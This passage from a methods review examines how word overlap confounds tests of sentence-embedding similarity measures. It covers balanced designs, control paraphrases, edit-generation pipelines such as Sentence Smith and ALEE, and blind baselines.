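
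Frias stratifies the pairs, computing the AUROC separately for close and distant pairs and then combining the two. Pooling all the pairs would bring the wording effect back as noise. In the additive example without scatter, the same-meaning pairs score 0.85 and 0.65 and the opposite pairs 0.80 and 0.60. The same-meaning pair scores higher in three of the four pooled comparisons, for an AUROC of 0.75, although it scores higher in every comparison within a column.

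Balancing the overlap takes deliberate work. Frias's first, handwritten set failed the balance check because overlap differed between groups that should have matched (0.721 against 0.520, *p* = 0.014). Frias generated the final set with overlap matched anchor by anchor and without loading any embedding model, so the models' scores could not influence the choice of sentences. A permutation test, which shuffles the labels to see how often chance gives a difference as large as the real one, found no significant imbalance (*p* between 0.108 and 0.980). With ten pairs per cell, such a test can easily miss a moderate imbalance, so the remaining difference in overlap is more informative than the *p*-value.

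The design also compares close and distant wording with the same meaning as a positive control, since a working experiment should detect this difference. If a measure separates neither meaning nor wording, the cause may be a bug, poor sentences or too few pairs. If it clearly separates wording but not meaning, bugs and poor sentences become much less likely explanations.

Another way to equalise overlap is to compare the anchor with sentences that share almost none of its words. *ALEE* (2026) tests embedding models on sentences in many languages, using an English original and an English foil that differ in one controlled respect. When the anchor is in another language, both English sentences share few words with it except names and borrowed words. This covers only the half of the design where the wording is far from the anchor's, and a model that handles it well may still give too much weight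 to shared words within one language.

With all four cells, a researcher can also test whether the effects of wording and meaning are additive by checking whether the gap between same and opposite meaning is equal at both levels of wording. Any difference between the two gaps is called an interaction. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used a 2 × 2 design on the internal activations of nine language models, the largest being Llama 2 70B from 2023. They crossed same or different word with same or different meaning, using words with several senses, such as "bank". They measured how far wording outweighs meaning with the following ratio.

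(same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

In the additive model this equals (l − d)/(l + d), which is 0.6 in the example above. It is 0 when wording and meaning count equally and 1 when only wording counts. Ait Hou and Hwa found that it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers of GPT-2 and was 0.45 for Llama 2 70B. Interactions were below 0.04 in every model, which they take as support for adding the effects. But 0.04 is a loose limit, because the two middle conditions in Llama 2 70B differed by only 0.041.

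### What the balanced test found

Frias's set has 80 pairs, split across two tasks with ten anchors per task and four pairs per anchor. One task is to judge whether two statements express the same hypothesis, and the other is to judge whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. Frias scored the pairs with nine configurations of seven embedding models, which gives 18 combinations of configuration and task.

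| Comparison | AUROC across the 18 combinations |
|---|---|
| Naive: close reversals against distant agreements | 0.000 in 13, at most 0.040 in all |
| Balanced: same against opposite meaning, overlap held constant | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Positive control: close against distant wording, meaning held constant | 0.975 to 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.000 means that every reversal scored higher than every restatement. This is unlikely to be luck even with ten anchors, since all ten would go the same way with probability 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.002, if each were equally likely to go either way. But the result comes from the choice of pairs. Once Frias held overlap constant, the same models on the same set mostly scored well above chance, with a median balanced AUROC of 0.740 on one task and 0.728 on the other. This is one reason to be careful with older claims that embeddings ignore negation, which researchers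 often tested on sentences with the natural imbalance in overlap.

The best models did better still when Frias compared only close pairs, where reversals and paraphrases both had an overlap of about 0.72. On the hypothesis task, the model bge reached an AUROC of 0.900, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 1.00, and mxbai reached 0.895. On the instruction task, bge reached 0.790 and mxbai 0.820. The whole interval was above 0.5 in 8 of the 18 combinations. The 0.900 is the highest of 18 estimates from small samples, so bge would probably score somewhat lower in a larger test.

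The positive control's near-perfect AUROC depends on how far apart in Jaccard the researcher places the close and distant pairs, so it doesn't show that wording matters more than meaning by any fixed amount. Here the pairs differed by about 0.64 on one task and 0.68 on the other. When Frias compared pairs whose Jaccard differed by only 0.08 to 0.16, the AUROC for wording fell to between 0.62 and 0.93. Meaning has no comparable scale, so nobody can say how large a reversal is in units of Jaccard.

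In an early comparison by Frias, reversals of meaning moved the embedding less than restatements in all 180 cases, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. The reversals shared far more words with their anchors than the restatements did, and Frias nearly published the effect of this confound as a finding. With word overlap held constant, reversals moved the embedding more than restatements in 29 of 36 comparisons.

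The additive model also explains why a fixed threshold works poorly even for a measure that is sensitive to meaning. In the worked example, the best threshold is 0.825 for close pairs and 0.625 for distant pairs, so no single threshold suits both. Frias found that the best cosine threshold differed between close and distant pairs by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.264. At five fixed thresholds between 0.30 and 0.95, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on same-meaning and opposite pairs) had a median of 0.525 and never exceeded 0.700. A similarity check in one deployed system, meant to catch rewrites that changed the meaning, approved all 56 such rewrites and all 15 faithful ones.

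The experiment has only ten pairs per cell, and when close and distant pairs are analysed separately, most of the confidence intervals include chance. One annotator labelled the pairs, and one researcher used a single language model to write all the sentences, in a narrow style of short instructions. The experiment shows convincingly that the naive design can produce an inverted verdict, but its ranking of embedding models is much less certain.

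### Corrections that failed on new text

Frias tried two corrections for any distortion of the score by shared wording, and fixed a pass mark of 0.70 balanced accuracy in advance. Frias fitted both corrections on the 80 pairs, then tested them on two other sets of rewritten instructions. The first set, which the project already had, contained 26 rewrites that changed the meaning and 5 that did not. A separate session of a language model, which saw none of the earlier text or code, wrote the second set, with 30 rewrites that changed the meaning and 10 that did not. Frias also reports an earlier test of an NLI model on the same two sets.

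| Repair | First set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the embedding model that did best in the balanced test | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Combine cosine and Jaccard in a fitted formula | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Replace cosine with an NLI model (AUROC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Chance is 0.5 for every entry. The combined formula's balanced accuracy of 0.750 looked like a success on the first set, and Frias had predicted that the formula would pass on the second. The 0.750 was fragile because the first set had only five faithful rewrites, so misjudging one more would lower the score by 0.10.

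Frias blames an unstable link between wording and meaning. Faithful rewrites had Jaccard scores from 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and from 0.06 to 0.79 in the second, so a rule that suited one set did not suit the other. Another possible cause is that *d* varies with the kind of change. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested Qwen3-Embedding-8B and another recent embedding model on triplets of an anchor, a paraphrase and a high-overlap foil. They counted a success only if the anchor and paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the foil. Both models were nearly perfect on CounterFact, where the foils mostly replace a named entity. On SugarCrepe++ they did best when the main object changed and did poorly when only an attribute, such as color, or a relation between objects changed. A correction fitted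 to one kind of edit can therefore fail on another, even if overlap has the same effect in both.

### Control edits

A full 2 × 2 design is not always practical, but every edit test can include a control. The reasoning comes from Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, a study of how language models' answers change when a researcher edits one detail of a prompt. They argue that every such edit is a "compound treatment", which combines the intended change with a change of wording. For example, changing a patient's gender in a medical question requires replacing words, and the model's answer may change because of the new words rather than the patient's gender.

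Yang and colleagues tested models on 919 medical questions where gender should not matter. An 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the gender terms and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.27). A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answer 7.4% and 6.0% of the time, a small but significant difference (*p* = 0.038). Without the paraphrases, a reader would have attributed all of the 14.9% to gender.

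The control paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit being tested. Yang and colleagues measure the share of the prompt's tokens that the edit changes, then have a language model paraphrase the original, with up to 50 attempts to match that share within half a percentage point. If none succeeds, they use the closest attempt that changes fewer tokens. They match the size because larger paraphrases change more answers. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%.

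The same method works for a similarity measure. For an anchor *a*, a foil *f* and a control paraphrase *c*, the quantity to test is how much lower the score of (*a*, *f*) is than the score of (*a*, *c*).

Δ = (s(a, a) − s(a, f)) − (s(a, a) − s(a, c)) = s(a, c) − s(a, f)

In the additive model this equals *d*, because the control is the "same meaning, close wording" cell of the 2 × 2 design. A paired t-test then checks whether the average Δ exceeds zero. It divides the average by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of their number. If four anchors give differences of 0.04, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.05, the average is 0.04, the standard error is 0.0108, *t* is 3.70 and the one-sided *p*-value is about 0.017. Some anchors score high with everything, and pairing removes that variation by subtracting within each anchor.

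Triplet accuracy and AUROC each give one number for a whole collection, so they need a different test. Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap. The researcher draws anchors at random with replacement, keeps each anchor's foil and control together, recomputes the difference between the edit and the control, and repeats this 1,000 times. The *p*-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference is zero or has the wrong sign. For many tests, a Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 12 tests and a level of 0.05, each test needs a *p*-value below about 0.004.

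With these methods, Yang and colleagues re-examined a published finding that gender and writing style affect models' decisions about medical care. Only 5 of 120 tests were still significant. All 5 were for "colorful" language, which adds exclamations and emphasis, on the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models from 2024. Repeating the unchanged prompt to measure random variation was not a sufficient control, because 14 of 24 effects exceeded that variation but 12 of those 14 were indistinguishable from the effect of paraphrasing.

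A control this strict could hide real effects, so Yang and colleagues tested it by swapping the patient's gender and asking whether the patient was male. The share of changed answers exceeded the control's by 84 and 96 percentage points on the two models. Raising the patient's age by one year, which should not affect the answer, gave one marginal result out of five on the smaller model (*p* = 0.046). In simulations, tests based on how much each answer's probability shifted were far better at detecting real effects than counts of changed answers. This suggests that edit tests should analyse the score differences as well as triplet accuracy, which records only their sign.

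The control has weaknesses. A paraphrase that slightly alters the meaning makes the control's effect too large and hides real effects, so a non-significant result means only that the test could not distinguish the edit from rewording. The study of medical care also had only 100 cases. Matching often fails for heavy edits. Of 196 edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 had a control of the right size, and the rest had controls that were too small. This makes the five significant results less secure, though Yang and colleagues think the mismatch was too small in most cases to explain them.

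Edits of the same size can also have different effects, because some words affect the score more than others. In *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) built 256 sentences, such as "The cat quickly vanishes.", from a template with a determiner, subject, adverb, verb and punctuation mark. They used every combination, so whether two sentences shared a subject was independent of whether they shared a verb, and compared every pair of sentences. For all-mpnet-base-v2, sharing the subject raised the cosine by 2.26 standard deviations, sharing the verb by 0.74 and sharing the adverb by 0.33. This model would give very different scores to a foil that replaces a noun and a control that replaces an adverb, even though both change the same number of words, so a careful control changes the same kind of word as the foil.

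### Regressing scores on overlap

Nikolaev and Padó's figures come from linear regression, which estimates how much each feature of a pair contributes to the score with the others held constant. Researchers can also use it on natural sentence pairs, where a balanced design is impossible. Kaster and colleagues explain a measure's score as a weighted sum of four kinds of similarity: meaning (as rated by people), sentence structure, shared words and word form. They put the variables on a common scale so that the weights are comparable. These are the weights for meaning and shared words on two collections, one of machine translations and one of STS pairs.

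| Measure | Translations: meaning | Translations: shared words | STS: meaning | STS: shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| LaBSE | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

BERTScore depends mostly on shared words in both collections, while Sentence-BERT depends more on meaning. The regression weights change with the collection, so they describe a measure only as used on a particular kind of text. They are also less reliable than estimates from a balanced design, because pairs with similar meanings tend to share words in natural text, which makes the two effects hard to separate. If the human ratings are noisy, the regression assigns some of the weight for meaning to shared words, because word overlap carries some of the information about meaning that the ratings missed.

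Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, recommend two regressions to test discriminant validity. The first predicts the score from suspected rival properties, such as topic and length. The second tests whether adding the score to those properties improves the prediction of human labels. None of the 17 papers they reviewed that measured social concepts such as bias from text fully showed discriminant validity. Their example is a score for whether a comment expresses gratitude, based on sentence embeddings. Topic variables alone explained 78% of the variation in this score, and length and punctuation explained about 2%. Adding the score to these variables raised the AUROC for human labels from 0.966 to 0.983.

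The 78% is less damaging than it looks because the topic variables summarise which words a comment contains, and "thanks" is both a word and the main evidence of gratitude. Controlling for the words therefore removes part of what the score should measure. Regressing similarity scores on lexical overlap carries the same risk, since two texts often share words because they say the same thing.

Feng, Shafiei and colleagues (2026), in *When Respondents Are Scarce*, compare this kind of subtraction with a method that varies the wording. They wanted to know whether embeddings group questionnaire items by subject or merely by repeated phrases. In one analysis they removed the part of each similarity score that shared words, letter sequences, common openings and length could predict. In another, a language model rewrote each item 30 times without the questionnaire's stock phrases, and they averaged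 the embeddings of the rewrites. The grouping by subject persisted after the wording controls in all three questionnaires. Averaging avoids having to estimate the effect of overlap, but it still depends on the language model keeping the meaning and not reusing the same few words in every rewrite.

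## How edited sentences are generated and checked

A control edit or a balanced design only works if each edited sentence differs from its anchor in the way the researcher intended. But every method of producing edits also tends to change something else, such as the sentence's grammar, length or plausibility. This artefact may affect the similarity score, and the researcher may then wrongly conclude that the measure detected the change of meaning.

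### Hand writing, rules and language models

Writing sentences by hand gives the most control but is slow. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, compare several collections that pair a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. SyntaxGym, whose items were designed by hand to avoid implausible sentences, supplied 1,018 pairs. BLiMP, which fills in templates automatically, supplied 66,993, some of them implausible. Handwritten pairs are not always close matches. One pair from a linguistics journal matches a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Hu and colleagues removed such cases by dropping the quarter of pairs with the largest edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sentence into the other.

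Templates and rules can produce thousands of edits with little effort by swapping two nouns, inserting "not" or replacing a word from a list, but they cannot check whether the result makes sense. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) identifies foils (deliberately incorrect captions) such as "The grass is eating the horse" and "A red fire not hydrant on a city sidewalk" in tests that use image captions.

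A more selective rule takes the replacement from WordNet, a database that links English words to their synonyms, opposites and more general terms, called hypernyms. For example, "animal" is a hypernym of "snake". Li and colleagues note that such lookups give control but often produce unnatural sentences with little variety.

LLMs write more fluently than templates but are harder to restrict to a single change. Given the caption "Two adult bears play fight in the water", a template replaced "water" with "soda", while ChatGPT replaced the bears with "a flock of ducks", changing the species, number and age of the animals. An LLM can also write a foil that is still true. If it changes "child" to "girl" in a caption about a child on a sofa, the new caption may still fit the photograph, so Hsieh and colleagues checked every foil against its image by hand. LLMs are still convenient where no good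 rules exist. Michail, Clematide and Sennrich (2025), in *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples*, used them to build a German–French test from news text.

### Editing a graph of the meaning

Sentence Smith is meant to combine the control of rules with the fluency of neural networks. It works in four steps and edits a representation of the sentence's meaning instead of editing the words directly.

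First, a neural network parses the sentence into Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that records who does what to whom as a graph. The nodes stand for concepts and the edges for relations between them. For "The big tiger bites the snake", the top node is *bite-01*, one listed sense of the verb. An edge labelled ARG0 leads to the biter, *tiger*, and one labelled ARG1 to the animal bitten, *snake*. Another edge connects *tiger* to *big*.

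Second, a rule changes the graph in one of five ways.

| Edit | Change to the graph | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Attach a negative marker to a random node | "The big tiger doesn't bite the snake" |
| Role swap | Exchange two random nodes | "The big snake bites the tiger" |
| Antonym | Replace a random node with its WordNet opposite | "The small tiger bites the snake" |
| Hypernym | Replace a random node with a more general term | "The big tiger bites an animal" |
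| Underspecification | Remove a random node at the edge of the graph | "The big tiger bites" |

Even in these examples, the role swap has the side effect of changing which animal is big, because *big* stays attached to the biter.

Third, another neural network generates a sentence from the edited graph. Fourth, the NLI check discards any sentence that does not clearly contradict the original. Li and colleagues note that the whole process needs only fairly small neural networks.

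One example starts with the sentence "I'm happy that things are going so well". The negation became "I'm happy things aren't going so well for me", and the antonym edit replaced "going" with "stopping". Both passed the filter. Underspecification produced "Happy things are going so well", and the NLI model gave a 96.2% probability that this follows from the original. The hypernym edit replaced "things" with "attributes", and the model labelled the result neutral. The role swap also failed the contradiction filter.

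The contradiction filter is poorly suited to hypernym and underspecification edits. A sentence that has only lost information normally follows from the original. If the tiger bites the snake, for example, it bites an animal. The filter should therefore reject most successful edits of these two types and keep those in which something else went wrong. One published underspecification foil changes "The reason for the crash is not known" to "The reason for the crash was known". The rule removed the negation node, so this foil is really a reversal. Results for these two types are therefore weak evidence of how measures handle a simple loss of detail.

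Two annotators checked 200 pairs and judged that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of them, depending on the annotator and the source of the sentences. They rated 34% to 45% of the foils less fluent than the original and 18% to 36% more fluent. They were asked only whether the meanings differed, so a foil would pass even if the difference came from an accidental error. *A Human Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation Systems* (2020) used a more detailed procedure for an earlier generation of these systems. Its annotators rated fluency and adequacy separately, sorted errors into types, and did not see a reference sentence, whose wording might have influenced them.

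### What misled the 29 embedding models

Li and colleagues tested 29 embedding models, released before 2025, on triplets of an original, a paraphrase and a foil. In 1,737 triplets, the paraphrases came from PAWS, a collection in which paraphrases share most of their words with the original (an average Jaccard similarity of 0.90). ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases in the other 11,456 triplets, where the average was 0.40.

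Average triplet accuracy across the models was 92% on the PAWS triplets and 58% on the ChatGPT ones. The best model on the ChatGPT triplets, sentence-t5-large, reached 82%, while six models scored the foil as more similar than the paraphrase more often than not. LaBSE, which was trained to find translations, ranked first on PAWS with 97% but twentieth on the ChatGPT triplets with 55%. The overlap confound probably explains much of this gap. Model rankings correlated only moderately with those on MTEB, the general embedding benchmark (Spearman 0.54).

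Li and colleagues break down their results by type of edit, reporting 30.96% for antonyms, 29.17% for negation, 20.84% for role swaps, 10.33% for underspecification and 8.69% for hypernyms. According to the heading, these are the percentages of cases in which the foil scored at least as high as the paraphrase. If that is right, antonyms and negation are the hardest edits. The paper concludes that embedding models do not capture negation well.

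But the five figures are probably shares of all the errors, not separate error rates. They add up to 99.99%, which separate error rates would do only by coincidence. They also look too low to be error rates. The published triplet accuracies imply that the models erred on about 37% of all the triplets, so at least one of the five rates would have to be that high. The text also describes hypernyms as accounting for about 9% of the models' confusions. If so, negation has a large share partly because it was the most common edit.

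If the shares cover both collections, dividing the number of errors for each triplet type by the number of triplets of that type gives a rough estimate of the actual error rates.

| Edit | Share of triplets | Share of errors | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 37% | 29% | 29% |
| Antonym | 30% | 31% | 39% |
| Underspecification | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Hypernym | 8% | 9% | 42% |
| Role swap | 16% | 21% | 49% |

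By this estimate, negation was the easiest edit and role swaps were the hardest. If the shares cover only the ChatGPT triplets, the rates are higher, but the easiest and hardest edits are the same.

### The same edits in 275 languages

*ALEE*, published in July 2026, extends Sentence Smith to other languages by using existing translations. It edits only the English sentence, then tests whether an embedding model places the translation closer to the English original than to the edited foil. For example, a sentence in Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh spoken in Switzerland, should be closer to "The doctor believes the treatment works" than to "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". The method therefore works for any language with English translations and doesn't need a parser for that language.

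The test uses three collections of translated texts, which cover 200, 61 and 275 languages. It drops underspecification and keeps the other four edits. It also narrows the role swap to the doer and the receiver of an action. The table gives triplet accuracy averaged over the 17 embedding models tested, where chance is 0.50.

| Edit | 200 languages | 61 languages | 275 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
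| Negation | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Role swap | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Antonym | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Hypernym | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Negation was the easiest edit on average in all three collections, though by only a point in the 61-language one. But on the 200-language collection, Nomic's multilingual model did worse on negation (0.79) than on any other edit.

LaBSE and a multilingual version of E5 performed best overall. Larger models did not always do better. Qwen3-Embedding-8B averaged 0.80 and came sixth, behind LaBSE at 0.88, although LaBSE is many times smaller. The comparison is not quite even, because the Qwen3 models and the top E5 model received an instruction to "represent every detail of this text to avoid matching to hard negatives". An E5 model of the same size without this instruction averaged about three points less than the top E5 model, but the two also differ in training,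 so the instruction may not be the reason.

Accuracy fell as texts grew longer. In the 61-language collection, it was 9.4% lower for texts of several sentences than for single sentences, and 15.4% lower for paragraphs. In the 275-language collection, it fell 16.0% from sentences to paragraphs. Each foil changes only one sentence, so the edit makes up a smaller part of a longer text. The procedure for paragraphs tries each sentence in order until one gives a foil that passes the filter, so edits fall as early in the paragraph as possible. The results don't show whether a change near the end would be harder to detect.

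Accuracy was also lower in languages with little text on the web. Across languages, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the amount of training text in the 200-language collection and 0.73 in the 275-language one. A low score for a rare language may therefore mean that the model handles the language poorly, regardless of the edit being tested.

### Whether the two studies disagree about negation

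*Sentence Smith* concludes that models handle negation poorly, while *ALEE* finds it the easiest edit. If the percentages in *Sentence Smith* are shares of errors, the two studies agree that negation is the easiest edit and differ mainly in the implied error rate for it, which is 29% in *Sentence Smith* and between 16% and 23% in *ALEE*.

The test designs may explain this difference. *ALEE* compares two nearly identical English sentences with one translation, so shared wording affects both scores about equally and a small response to "not" can decide which sentence scores higher. Sentence Smith compares a close foil with a reworded paraphrase. This introduces the overlap confound, so a model can lower its score for the negation and still rank the foil above the paraphrase. In the additive model, the first design measures roughly *d*, the effect of meaning, and the second measures *d* minus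 the foil's wording advantage.

This is one reading of the results, and neither study tests it. The two studies also used mostly different models and texts. A direct test would score the same foils with the same models, once against a translation and once against an English paraphrase.

### What the generator changes by accident

AMR leaves out some of the information in a sentence, including aspects of tense, so the generator has to fill it in and sometimes departs from the original. Among the published foils, a role swap also changed "says" to "said", and an antonym edit that replaced "near" with "far" also turned "carcasses" into a single carcass. Names can change too. One foil turned the Neon Museum into the "Neo Museum" and a woman celebrating her birthday into a man, and another, meant to contain an antonym, turned "David Willetts" into "David Blankts". Embedding models can be highly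 sensitive to such errors, since some recent ones detect replaced names almost perfectly.

In both studies, the foils pass through the parser and the generator, but the originals and the paraphrases do not. A foil can therefore lose similarity through the edit or the regeneration, and the test doesn't separate the two effects. Running each original through the parser and the generator without editing the graph fixes this. Let *a* be the anchor, *r* the regenerated anchor and *f* the foil.

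s(a, a) − s(a, f) = [s(a, a) − s(a, r)] + [s(a, r) − s(a, f)]

The first bracket is the drop caused by regeneration, and the second is the drop caused by the edit. If the three scores were 1.00, 0.93 and 0.90, regeneration would account for 0.07 of the drop and the edit for 0.03. In the cross-lingual design, the researcher would compare the translation with *r* and *f* instead of with the human-written original and *f*. Neither study reports this control. Regeneration errors usually push the foil further from the anchor, so both tests are probably easier than the edits alone would make them, and the accuracies probably overstate how well models detect the intended changes.

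Length can have the same effect. A foil that has lost a phrase can be further from the translation because content is missing, so a model could pick the original without detecting the edit. In the 200-language collection, the median original has 24 tokens and the median foil 20, but these medians don't show how much each sentence shrank, because not every original yielded a foil. In the 61-language collection, the median foil is longer than the median original (44 tokens against 38), probably because longer texts offer more chances to make a successful edit. A researcher can check for this artefact by comparing lengths within pairs and reporting accuracy separately for the pairs where they match.

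Role swaps often produce nonsense. One swap in *ALEE*, applied to a sentence about tidal forces between galaxies, ended with "the team forcing the dark matter of the galaxy to darken". Li and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a horse eating leaves becomes leaves eating a horse. Both papers argue that such foils are still valid because their meaning differs from the original's. That difference does show that the foil is not a paraphrase, but a measure may give it a lower score because the sentence is strange, not because the roles changed. Success on such an item is therefore weak evidence that the measure tracks roles.

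The two papers also measure quality differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. *ALEE* found 96% to 98% of its sampled foils grammatical, while Sentence Smith found 34% to 45% of its foils less fluent than the originals. A grammatical sentence can still read worse than the original or, like the galaxy sentence, make no sense.

### How an NLI filter shapes the test

Filtering foils with an NLI model removes those that failed to change the meaning, but it also removes real changes that the model misses. If the model misses 30% of role swaps, a second NLI model that misses the same ones would score 70% on the full set of swaps but nearly 100% on the filtered set. NLI models used as similarity measures therefore have an advantage on filtered tests. Sentence encoders trained partly on NLI data may have a smaller advantage.

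*ALEE* filters less strictly. It runs the NLI model in both directions and rejects a foil if each sentence entails the other, or if the probability of entailment exceeds 0.8 in either direction. The paper acknowledges that this still tends to reject hypernym foils, because a sentence normally entails its more general version. In the 200-language collection, 1,012 English sentences yielded 558 negation foils but only 216 hypernym foils.

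Li and colleagues tested whether their strict filter had determined the ranking of models. They built a second set from foils that the NLI model rated neutral with a probability between 50% and 80%, so the two sets had no foil in common. The two sets' rankings of the 29 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.91, and sentence-t5-large was first again, although its triplet accuracy fell from 82% to 73%. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on the threshold. The same NLI model selected both sets, so a different kind of filter might still change the ranking. People could check this by labelling a sample of the discarded foils as well as the accepted ones.

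### Blind baselines

Image-caption tests show most clearly that artefacts can determine a test's result. A model receives an image and has to choose between the correct caption and an incorrect one, called a foil. In one example from Hsieh and colleagues, the two captions differ only in which of two people wears white and which wears black. The tests are meant to measure whether the model captures how the parts of a scene relate to each other.

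Hsieh and colleagues gave the captions, without the images, to Vera, a model that estimates how plausible a statement is, and to a second model that scores grammar. Each model chose the caption it scored higher. On 9 of 10 existing tasks, these blind models beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP, which embeds images and captions together to compare them. Most of the incorrect captions, or foils, came from templates, which can produce implausible sentences such as "the grass is eating the horse" that are easy to reject without the image.

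The researchers then built a new test, SugarCrepe, in three stages. First, ChatGPT wrote incorrect captions, called foils, under instructions to keep them fluent and sensible. People then removed any foils that still described the image correctly. The third stage balanced the pairs so that neither plausibility nor grammar favoured the correct captions overall. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the foil's plausibility score from the correct caption's and did the same for grammar. They placed the pairs on a grid according to these two differences and matched each cell with the one where both differences have the opposite sign. From the larger of the two cells, they kept only as many pairs as the smaller one held. If 80 pairs favour the correct caption by a certain amount and 20 favour the foil by the same amount, 20 of each remain. Always picking the more plausible caption would score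 80% on these pairs before this step and 50% after it.

The final test has 7,512 examples. It leaves out sentences with shuffled words, which are rarely fluent, and negated sentences, because the word "no" or "not" identifies them as foils. Training methods that had seemed to improve models' understanding of scenes helped much less on this test than on earlier ones.

The same check suits any edit test for text. The researcher hides the anchor and has text-only scorers choose between the two candidates, which are the paraphrase and the foil in Sentence Smith and the two English sentences in *ALEE*. Useful scorers include a plausibility model, a grammar model, the probability from a language model, and simple rules such as "choose the longer sentence" or "choose the one without *not*". If any of them does much better than 50%, the candidates differ in something besides their relation to the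 anchor. Sentence Smith's human ratings allow a rough estimate of how well fluency alone would do. Among the ChatGPT triplets, annotators found about 44% of foils less fluent than the original and 21% more fluent, so someone who picked the more fluent sentence, and guessed at random when they were equal, would choose the original about 61% of the time.

A successful blind baseline shows that the artefact could have produced a similarity measure's result, not that it did. The measure's accuracy should therefore be compared with the blind accuracy instead of with 50%. Repeating the test on a balanced subset, as in SugarCrepe, checks more directly whether the measure used the artefact.

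Language-model probability needs care as a blind scorer, because it depends on both the message a sentence expresses and whether the sentence is grammatical. Hu and colleagues write the probability of a sentence *s* as a sum over the messages *m* it could express, and over whether the speaker expressed the message grammatically (*g* = 1) or not (*g* = 0).

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

A sentence can be improbable because its grammar is wrong or because few people would say it. GPT-2 gave the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon. Because a meaning-changing edit alters the message, some difference in probability between a paraphrase and its foil is unavoidable. It is therefore more realistic to balance these differences across the test, so that the paraphrase and the foil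 are each more probable about equally often, than to try to eliminate them.

A blind scorer should choose within each pair, because a pooled test could miss an artefact that is clear within the pairs. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs. When they pooled the sentences and tried to separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones by a score, the AUROC never exceeded 0.75, even after they corrected for length and word frequency.

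Passing a blind test rules out shortcuts only for the scorers the researchers tried. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (2025) found that text-only models match CLIP on several caption tests by using differences in caption length or likelihood. It makes a similar criticism of SugarCrepe, where models other than those used for balancing, including some from the same family, can still exploit differences between correct captions and foils. It recommends fixing these differences, adding more foils for each image, and using tests that match images and texts together.

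As another safeguard, a later version of the test, SugarCrepe++, adds a second correct caption in different words. A model succeeds only if it ranks both correct captions above the foil. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that methods trained on specially written foils lose a substantial part of their accuracy under this rule. A model that has learned to recognise one style of correct caption may not recognise the same content in other words.

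## Paraphrase tests

A paraphrase test checks whether a score stays high when only the wording changes. Measures use different ranges, so the fairest figure to compare is the margin, calculated with the paraphrase in place of the foil. A margin near 0 means the rewording hardly affected the score, and a margin near 1 means the paraphrase scored like an unrelated text.

### How much wording each edit replaces

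The usual edits range from reordering words to replacing all of them. These examples are invented and share the anchor sentence "The committee approved the budget on Monday". Back-translation means translating a text into another language and back.

| Edit | Result | Jaccard with the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | "On Monday the committee approved the budget" | 1.00 |
| Active to passive | "The budget was approved by the committee on Monday" | 0.75 |
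| Synonym replacement | "The committee passed the budget on Monday" | 0.71 |
| Back-translation | "The committee adopted the budget last Monday" | 0.50 |
| Full rewriting | "Members signed off the spending plan at the start of the week" | 0.07 |
| Translation | "Der Ausschuss billigte am Montag den Haushalt" | 0.00 |

The order can vary, since three synonyms in a short sentence replace more wording than a back-translation that returns most of the original.

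Changing the wording affects some measures far more than others. In a test of 18 measures by Nikiema and colleagues, translation into French lowered scores by 0.83 of the range on BERTScore, 0.36 on all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.22 on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, assuming identical pairs score 1. On the OpenAI model, substituting synonyms lowered scores by 0.23, about as much as translating the whole text. Translation also tests how well a model handles the other language, so the drop for all-mpnet-base-v2, an English model, reflects both sensitivity to wording and poor handling of French.

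Testing one paraphrase per anchor covers only one of many possible rewordings. In *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space*, Bedratyuk (2026) generated more than 300,000 sentences by filling template slots with different words, and found that curved surfaces fit each cloud of related embeddings better than flat ones. Distances from one anchor therefore don't fully describe how the variants lie relative to each other. The study doesn't test whether similarity scores stay high, and its template sentences are close in meaning but aren't natural paraphrases.

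### Few pairs mean exactly the same

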